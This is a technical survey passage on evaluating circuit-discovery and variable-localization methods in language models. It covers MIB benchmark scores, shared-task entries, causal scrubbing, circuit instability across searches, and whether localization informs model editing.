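EAP's CMD on GPT-2 small was about ten times as high with mean ablation as with counterfactual values. But MIB tests every circuit by putting counterfactual values on the edges outside it, which favours a search that used the same values. On the known circuit, where no such advantage exists, mean and optimal ablation did slightly better than counterfactual values, though that result comes from only one small, specially trained model. These scores therefore support using the same replacement value in the search as in the test, but they don't show that counterfactual values reveal more of the true circuit.

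Scores for whole components usually gave worse circuits than scores for edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching of components had a CPR of 0.28, or 0.76 with integrated gradients, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, which scores edges. In several other combinations of task and model, the component scores had a CPR of about 0.26. That is close to the 0.25 a method would get if all nine circuits had zero faithfulness and faithfulness then rose in a straight line from the last circuit to the full network.

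Component scores with integrated gradients did better than EAP-IG on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, with a CPR of 1.87 compared with 1.05. Some of their disadvantage on other tasks probably comes from how MIB counts a component's size, but these results don't show how much.

Changing only the attribution rule avoids both problems. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this by replacing the gradients in MIB's two best baselines with those from RelP, the method with a modified backward pass, so any difference in the scores comes from the gradients.

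### Combining methods and filtering unstable edges

In 2025, Arad and colleagues opened the benchmark to other teams as the shared task of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, suspected that each search method favours different components, so combining several might give a more reliable ranking. Their best entry averages four scores for every edge, one each from EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning. They started the edge-pruning mask from EAP-IG's scores and trained it for 1,000 steps. Because mask values can't be negative, they took the direction of each edge's effect from either the original EAP-IG score or the gradient with respect to the mask.

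The table gives their results on the private test set.

| Method | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 small | CPR, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CPR, colour questions in Qwen-2.5 | Mean CPR | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG baseline | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

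The combination raised the mean CPR by 15% but left the mean CMD unchanged. The baseline's CPR was already above 1, which means its circuits outperformed the full network. The combined circuits outperform it by more, but they do not describe it more closely. The tuning encouraged this, because Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings that minimised CMD minus CPR on the validation data. CMD was already near zero and CPR has no upper limit, so there was more room to lower that score by raising CPR.

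Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they select edges from them. They found that some scores are unstable. Over ten resamples of the training data, 9.1% of the edges changed sign on IOI in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% did on the colour questions in Qwen-2.5. They tried three changes:

- *Filtering.* They score each edge on ten resamples, compute a confidence interval for its mean score, and keep the edge only if the interval is clear of a threshold on one side of zero.
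- *A minimum share of helpful edges.* If the share is 0.6 and the circuit has 100 edges, 60 come from the top of the positive scores. The other 40 have the largest absolute scores among the remaining edges.
- *Integer programming.* A solver looks for the connected circuit with the highest total score, instead of adding one edge at a time as Hanna and colleagues do.

The filter is less strict than it seems, because Nikankin and colleagues divide the spread of an edge's mean score across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. That spread already estimates the standard error, so with ten resamples their nominal 95% interval is about a third of the usual width.

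On the public test set, the paper's chosen combinations beat its own baseline in four of six cases on each score. Most of the gains were tiny. For example, the CMD on GPT-2 small fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294, and the only CPR gain above 3% was on IOI in Qwen-2.5, from 2.27 to 2.51. On the validation data, filtering alone raised the CPR in all six cases, but it worsened the CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5 from 0.025 to 0.285. This makes filtering alone risky for a researcher who wants to describe the whole mechanism.

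Integer programming found circuits with much higher total edge scores than step-by-step selection, but they were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores are the limiting factor. This fits the earlier examples of AND and OR circuits, where the effects of single edges don't add up to their joint effect.

Scores from different teams are not fully comparable either. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for the same baseline on IOI in GPT-2 small, while MIB reports 1.85. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published baselines. In their overall results, Arad and colleagues list the entries' scores on the private test set beside baseline scores identical to those MIB reports for the public one. They did not measure computing time, so the table can't show whether a small gain is worth the extra training.

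### Finding variables with different kinds of mediator

In MIB's second track, a researcher submits a map into new coordinates, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that should hold a hypothesised variable. The score is interchange intervention accuracy. The table shows it for three variables in Llama-3.1, with the mean over layers first and the best layer's score in brackets.

| Method | Country of a city | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer |
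|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) | 77% (91%) |
| Mask over neurons | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) | 66% (73%) |
| Mask over principal components | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) | 53% (74%) |
| Mask over dictionary features | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) | 58% (65%) |
| Full vector | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) | 46% (68%) |

The results for the position of the right answer come from the colour questions. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. The three masks learn which of a fixed set of coordinates to swap, whereas DAS learns its own directions. Swapping the full vector needs no training, and comparing a method with this baseline shows how much it gains by swapping only part of the vector.

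Comparing methods by their best layer can make them look too similar. When the variable was the answer itself, the full vector and DAS both reached 100% in Llama-3.1's best layer. Late in the network, copying the whole vector at the last token copies the other prompt's answer, which is what the hypothesis predicts. Averaged over all layers, the full vector scored 77% and DAS 94%. But the average penalises a method for layers in which the model doesn't store the variable at all.

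For the carry in Gemma-2, though, the mask over neurons did better than DAS. It averaged 33% and reached 43% in its best layer, while DAS averaged 31% and reached 35%. All the methods did poorly on this test, so the hypothesis that Gemma-2 uses a separate carry may be wrong. It may instead add by parallel routes, perhaps like those the attribution graph suggested for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why dictionary features did no better than neurons

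Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but a mask over neurons selects a group, and a large enough group can carry a variable even if each of its members also carries other information. This weakens the advantage one would expect dictionary features to have. The dictionary's directions are fixed before the search begins, so if none of them matches the variable, or if several features each hold a part of it, the mask can't correct for this. A mask over features must also choose among many more entries than a mask over neurons, and for the colour questions it has only about 100 examples to learn from.

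The comparison is fair in terms of supervision because both masks train on the same pairs of prompts with the same target answers. The dictionaries tested were no better as a starting point for finding a variable the researcher had already named, though a better dictionary might be.

The result also has little bearing on the main reasons for using a dictionary, because MIB doesn't test whether a person can understand the selected neurons or features, or whether the search can reveal a variable that nobody had thought of. The result is consistent with the finding by Marks and colleagues that circuits of features need far fewer nodes than circuits of neurons, because a mask in this track can select any number of neurons.

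### Adding a non-linear step to the rotation

One team entered the variable track of the shared task, with two extensions of DAS. The larger one passes the rotated activations through a small two-layer network during training. The simpler one only applies tanh, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1.

On the facts about cities in Llama-3.1, both versions improved considerably on DAS. The simpler version raised the mean accuracy from 58% to 70% for the country, from 75% to 84% for the continent and from 63% to 72% for the language. The larger version's means were within a point of these. For the carry, the simpler version scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. On the colour questions, the gains over DAS were at most four points, and the larger version did slightly better for some variables.

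Arad and colleagues think the gains suggest that non-linear mediators are promising, but they ask for further checks that the variable is in the model and not in the map. Their caution is justified because Sutter and colleagues found non-linear matches even in untrained networks. Repeating the search on an untrained Llama-3.1 would be a useful control.

The gains may have another explanation. The team used the extra network only during training, so the larger version's map may be close to an ordinary rotation at test time. If so, the non-linear step may have helped the search find a better linear subspace, and the gains would not be evidence that the model stores facts about cities in a non-linear form.

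### Isolating facts and steering text

The facts about cities come from RAVEL, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues used to test HyperDAS. Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced RAVEL in 2024, and in their own comparison on Llama-2-7B, a version of DAS did best. This version is trained both to change the chosen attribute and to leave the others alone, which are the two things RAVEL measures. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without being trained to do either. The result therefore shows the value of supervision as well as the value of directions that combine several neurons.

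AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well methods detect a given concept in a text and steer Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters into writing about it. A steered answer must also follow the user's instruction and read fluently. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. For detection, the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept was among the best methods. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

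Supervision confounds this comparison more than the one in MIB, because the other trained methods learned from labelled examples of each concept. For the sparse autoencoder, AxBench used an existing feature whose automatically written label matched the concept. These labels describe which texts activate a feature. A feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later found that steering worked two to three times as well when they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, so much of the gap in steering may have come from choosing the wrong features. Good steering is also not evidence of mediation, because an added vector can activate a dormant pathway.

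### Running several searches in one library

MIB's tasks and prompts are fixed, so its results don't show which method will work best on a new task. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes how CircuitKIT, the library mentioned earlier, runs thirteen circuit searches on a researcher's own data. The library stores the results of every search in the same format and applies the same six checks to each circuit. It can also turn structured data, such as a table of questions and answers, into pairs of original and counterfactual prompts.

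Seth and colleagues include several checks because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. With a common library, a researcher can hold the ablation and the data constant and see whether the ranking stays the same. The researcher still has to match circuit sizes, because some methods select whole components by default and others select single neurons.

Only six of the thirteen methods have been tested on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Seth and colleagues have validated the other seven, including RelP, only on IOI in GPT-2 small. Those results are weak evidence that these seven methods will work elsewhere, because exact edge patching nearly matched the full network on IOI in GPT-2 small but not in Qwen-2.5.

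## What a search result establishes about a model

Researchers can overinterpret a search result even when the method does well on benchmarks. Suppose a search finds that head A has a large indirect effect on the choice between "is" and "are". Researchers would need other tests to show that the network needs head A, that head A represents grammatical number, or that head A is the best place to edit.

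| Claim about a part of the network | Further test |
|---|---|
| Changing it affects the output on this task | Patch it exactly on new prompts |
| The network needs it | Remove it and leave everything else intact |
| It is enough for the behaviour | Keep it and replace everything else |
| It represents a named concept | Swap its value between prompts for which rival concepts predict different outputs |
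| It is the only such part | Search again with other data and settings, and look for rivals that pass the same tests |
| It is the best place to edit | Edit there and elsewhere, and compare the results |

### Necessity, sufficiency and meaning

The XOR network from Hadad and colleagues shows that a circuit can be sufficient without including every component the full network needs. Component 1 is sufficient because it alone gives the full network's output, x₂, while components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do 4 and 5. But removing only component 2 from the full network changes the output to x₁ XOR x₂, because component 3 is no longer cancelled.

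Neither test shows what a component represents. If head A's output differs between "The key" and "The keys", it might carry either grammatical number or the presence of a final "s". Swapping in its output from "The children" distinguishes the two. If head A carries number, the network should now favour "are" after "The key", but if it carries the final letter, the network should still favour "is". A swap along a trained direction can succeed through a dormant pathway, and a flexible enough map can produce a match by itself, so a claim about what the component represents also needs the controls described earlier for those cases.

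### Testing a whole hypothesis

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a claim about what information each component carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that only head A matters among the heads in its layer, and only because it carries the subject's number. In outline, the test works as follows:

1. Run the network on "The key".
2. Replace head A's output with its output on "The dog", which also has a singular subject.
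3. Replace the outputs of the other heads in that layer with their outputs on random prompts.
4. Measure how well the network still chooses the verb, and repeat for many prompts.

If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should do little harm to performance. Performance should fall if later layers also use head A's information about the noun itself. An ordinary ablation could show that head A matters, but not which part of its information matters. A fuller test would check each step of the proposed mechanism by applying the same rule to the components that feed head A.

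A vague hypothesis passes the test more easily than a precise one. If a researcher claims that every detail of the prompt matters to every component, the only permitted replacement for an activation is the activation itself, so performance can't change. The score is therefore informative only if we also know how much the hypothesis rules out. When Chan and colleagues tested the standard account of the heads that continue repeated sequences, the simplest version recovered only part of the model's performance, and more detailed versions recovered more.

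*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) turns three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests: the circuit performs like the full network, the rest of the network contributes nothing to the behaviour, and no edge in the circuit is redundant. Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into the models, had the ideal properties, while the circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Makou and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

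A circuit can also pass on average but fail on a recognisable type of prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. Comparing a circuit with random ones of the same size is a much easier test to pass. Makou and colleagues found that all 75 of their circuits beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. But these random sets didn't have to connect the input to the output, so beating them is only weak evidence that the search chose the right edges.

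### Why a search may return a different circuit next time

A search estimates each edge's importance from a sample of prompts, so a new sample can change the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) writes the circuit C as

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

Here Ŝ(e) is the estimated score of edge e, A is the rule for selecting edges, and Λ is the set of settings, such as the threshold. An edge's true score is its importance over all the prompts that represent the behaviour. The estimate varies with the prompts and replacement values the researcher uses, but researchers seldom report this uncertainty.

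Small errors in the scores can produce large differences between circuits. Suppose an edge's true score is 0.1 and its score has a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt. Averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 0.1. If the threshold for keeping an edge is also 0.1, a search keeps this edge about half the time. If two searches run on the same model and task with separate samples of prompts, the probability that both keep the edge is 25%, and the probability that at least one does is 75%. With 100 edges that every search keeps and 600 borderline edges like this one, the two searches share about 250 of the 550 edges that either selects, an overlap of 0.45.

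Nikankin and colleagues, for example, found sign changes when they resampled the training data. Makou and colleagues report further evidence that gradient-based scores vary widely across inputs and that circuits depend on the search settings. Rephrasing the prompts can also add variation, because it can change both which components the model uses and the estimates of their effects.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

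Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect different mechanisms. In their copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They divided the words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control that mixed the bands. The same rule solved the task in every band.

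One study ran ACDC on five Pythia models, searching three times with fresh prompts for each model and condition. The searches produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours. The study chose each model's threshold on the control condition, so that tuning it separately for each band couldn't create differences between bands.

The overlap in the table is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The accuracy figures are the averages for circuits tested on their own condition and on the other conditions.

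| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the larger models, circuits from different bands overlap little, but circuits from the same band overlap only slightly more. A researcher who ran one search per band could not see this, and might conclude from the low overlap that the models handle rare words differently. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for a band, yet a circuit from one search did as well on another search's prompts as on its own.

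In the four larger models, keeping the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the small core common to all conditions and the full circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, that core retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit can therefore discard a mechanism along with the noise, because each search may find a different one of several interchangeable edges.

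The evidence doesn't rule out slight specialisation. In one test, the edges outside the core raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on the band they came from. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the choice of replacement values, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. However, zero ablation left the three largest models almost unable to do the task, so any difference would have been hard to see. Under mean ablation, the advantage in these models was 4.8 to 6.9 points but was not statistically significant.

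The main comparisons were repeated on subject-verb agreement, again with 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure but worked almost equally well across frequency bands. Only one advantage, of 1.9 points in Pythia-410M, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the copying task, low-frequency circuits had been consistently larger in the four bigger models, but this pattern did not recur.

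### When different circuits express one mechanism

Two circuits can describe the same mechanism if they differ only in which of several equivalent routes carries a signal. For example, suppose heads B and C both copy the subject's number to the final position, and either is enough. One search may keep the edge through B and another the edge through C, but both circuits describe the same mechanism. If B copied the number while C looked up a memorised answer for each noun, the circuits would describe different mechanisms, even if they gave the same output on every training prompt.

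Testing each circuit on the other condition's prompts can separate these cases when the mechanisms give different answers there. To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Seven models learned to do both. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on MLPs.

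In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Circuits had 99.9% accuracy on their own rule and 57.7% on the other. This makes the small differences in the frequency experiment more informative, because the same procedure found large differences between circuits for different rules. The control is an easy case, though, because two mechanisms in a pretrained model may share many more components.

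A circuit can also transfer well because it is large enough to contain separate mechanisms for both conditions. In the copying experiment, circuits for the two lower frequency bands transferred better to the two higher bands than the reverse (92.1% against 71.7% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B). Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits. A researcher should therefore match circuit sizes before treating transfer as evidence of a shared mechanism.

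Swapping activations between conditions gives only limited evidence that the model uses the same mechanism in both. When Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band, the output followed that other prompt at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the swap worked best at late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the vector may already contain the answer. The swap could therefore succeed even if two different mechanisms had produced the answers.

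A high overlap in components doesn't establish a common mechanism either, because the same component can do different things on different prompts. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that one head in the IOI task kept its general role across prompt templates but carried different internal signals.

Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on separate data, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and testing only the edges that most of the searches find. Repeating the search reduces sampling noise, but it can't correct an error that every search shares, such as a poorly chosen counterfactual. Their searches kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so they could miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

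### Averaging gradients over paraphrases

One response to unstable circuits is to make the prompts more varied before scoring the components. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose Spectral Circuit Analysis, which needs paraphrases but no counterfactual prompts. It works in three steps:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts. Compute how the task's loss changes with the model's weights, and average these gradients over each prompt's paraphrases.
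2. Treat the attention heads in each layer as one block and the MLP weights as another. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the averaged gradients.
3. Score each component by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of parameters, and multiply by how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across prompts.

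Averaging should partly cancel changes specific to one phrasing and keep changes the task requires. If so, the result depends less on how the researcher words a prompt. It also no longer depends on a counterfactual, although the loss still needs a contrast between right and wrong answers.

The ranking's results in GPT-2 small are promising. On most of twelve tasks, patching its highest-ranked heads changed the output about as quickly as patching those ranked highest by edge attribution patching. On IOI, its top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that researchers had traced by hand, as did the top ten from EAP-IG. Over the whole ranking, however, average precision was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the methods that use counterfactuals. The results were less consistent in Pythia-160M, where two heads that the analysis labelled specific to IOI had almost no effect on IOI.

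None of these results shows that the method finds the same heads when the prompts change. The closest test varied the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15, with three random seeds for each number, and the average precision stayed between 0.651 and 0.677. But two lists can score equally well and contain different heads. With 26 heads in the reference circuit, two lists of ten could both be entirely correct and have no head in common.

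More paraphrases didn't improve the top of the list either. With two paraphrases, 97% of the top ten heads were correct, compared with 87% with fifteen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra paraphrases add little useful variety. They also measured how much wording changes the gradients. On IOI, the difference between the gradients for two paraphrases of the same prompt was 57% as large as the difference between the averaged gradients for two different prompts. On questions about coloured objects, it was 81% as large.

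Zhang and colleagues also use the method to sort components into those that serve all tasks, one family of tasks or a single task. These labels depend partly on the settings. Lowering the threshold for a universal component by 20% changed 36 of 168 labels, while similar changes to the other thresholds changed at most three. To address the instability problem, they would have to run the search on separate sets of prompts, compare the selected heads, and test whether each set of heads works on the other prompts. Their current evidence supports using the method to search without counterfactuals, but their claim that it is consistent remains largely untested.

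### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even unlimited data would not guarantee a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained multi-layer perceptrons on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several explanations both when they started from a circuit and interpreted it, and when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Multiple circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit had multiple interpretations, and multiple algorithms passed the causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

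The XOR network shows why testing both necessity and sufficiency doesn't solve the problem. Its six components form 64 possible groups, counting the empty one, and 16 of these output x₂ when the others are set to zero. Five are minimal in the sense that removing any part breaks them:

- component 1 alone
- components 2 and 4
- components 2 and 5
- components 3 and 4
- components 3 and 5

Each group is sufficient, and each is necessary as a whole because removing it leaves a network that always outputs 0. The groups suggest different algorithms. Component 1 copies x₂, while components 2 and 4 compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ and combine them to recover x₂.

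Choosing the smallest explanation would select component 1, which is the simplest way to compute the answer but an incomplete account of what the network does. A researcher who relied on it would wrongly predict that damaging component 2 has no effect. Simplicity can justify choosing one description for a particular purpose, but the other routes remain active.

Another reply is to use stricter interventions. Suppose the researcher replaces the components outside a proposed circuit with their values on random inputs. If all those values come from the same random input, they cancel and each of the five circuits passes. If each component's value comes from a separate random input, the values no longer cancel, all five circuits fail, and only a circuit that includes components 1 to 5 passes on every input. The stricter test removes the ambiguity here, but it creates combinations of activations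 that the network never produces by itself. The researcher has to decide whether an explanation should cover those combinations.

Makou and colleagues show that at least part of the problem persists at a larger scale, though it may matter less in trained language models than in tiny networks whose explanations can be listed exhaustively. In the four larger models, every circuit for the copying task retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing any of them reduced accuracy to almost zero. The circuits were still not unique, since between 52% and 79% of the edges were missing from at least one other search on the same band.

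But those circuits shared a large core, whose edges involved many of the heads known to copy repeated sequences. This result is weaker than that of Méloux and colleagues, because it doesn't show that several different algorithms fit a language model equally well. Different sets of edges may represent the same algorithm. The experiment also can't establish whether the model has several independent routes or the search found overlapping descriptions of one route. Ablating several circuits separately and together would help distinguish these possibilities.

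Méloux and colleagues consider a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets a researcher control it. This is reasonable when the competing explanations give the same predictions in every case of interest. It is less satisfactory for claims about new inputs or damage to the network, because explanations that match on the original tests may give different predictions there. Researchers can use those differences to choose the next experiment.

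### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Finding where a model retrieves a fact doesn't directly show where to change that fact. Causal tracing restores an activation while the model's weights stay fixed. An edit changes the weights, and it should produce the new answer for other phrasings of the question without changing unrelated facts.

Suppose layer 5 raises the logit of "Seattle" by 3 whenever the subject is the Space Needle. Restoring the output of layer 5 would recover the original answer, so a trace would identify layer 5. But a researcher could edit layer 20 to raise the logit of "Paris" by 5 for the same subject. If the two logits were otherwise equal, the model would answer "Paris" although layer 5 still promoted "Seattle". The edit would work because layer 20 can detect the subject and affect the answer, even though it never stored the original fact.

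*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with the success of edits in the same layers. The tracing results were essentially no help in choosing the best MLP layer to edit. In one variant of the editing task, tracing effects were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. A large tracing effect is therefore a poor reason to choose a layer for editing, although this doesn't show that the traces were wrong about the original computation.

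Localisation may be more useful when it identifies how a mechanism works. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues (2024) restricted edits to the components that look up facts about a subject. These edits were more robust to new question formats and harder to reverse by further training than edits to components chosen by their effects on the output. A researcher would miss this advantage by checking only whether the edited model gives the new answer to the original question.

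A successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour originally resided, because the edit may work by activating a dormant pathway. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference from edit to location more directly by optimising edits at randomly chosen places. Some of these edits worked as well as training the whole model to change the behaviour. Evidence for a particular location therefore requires comparing the edit there with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere.
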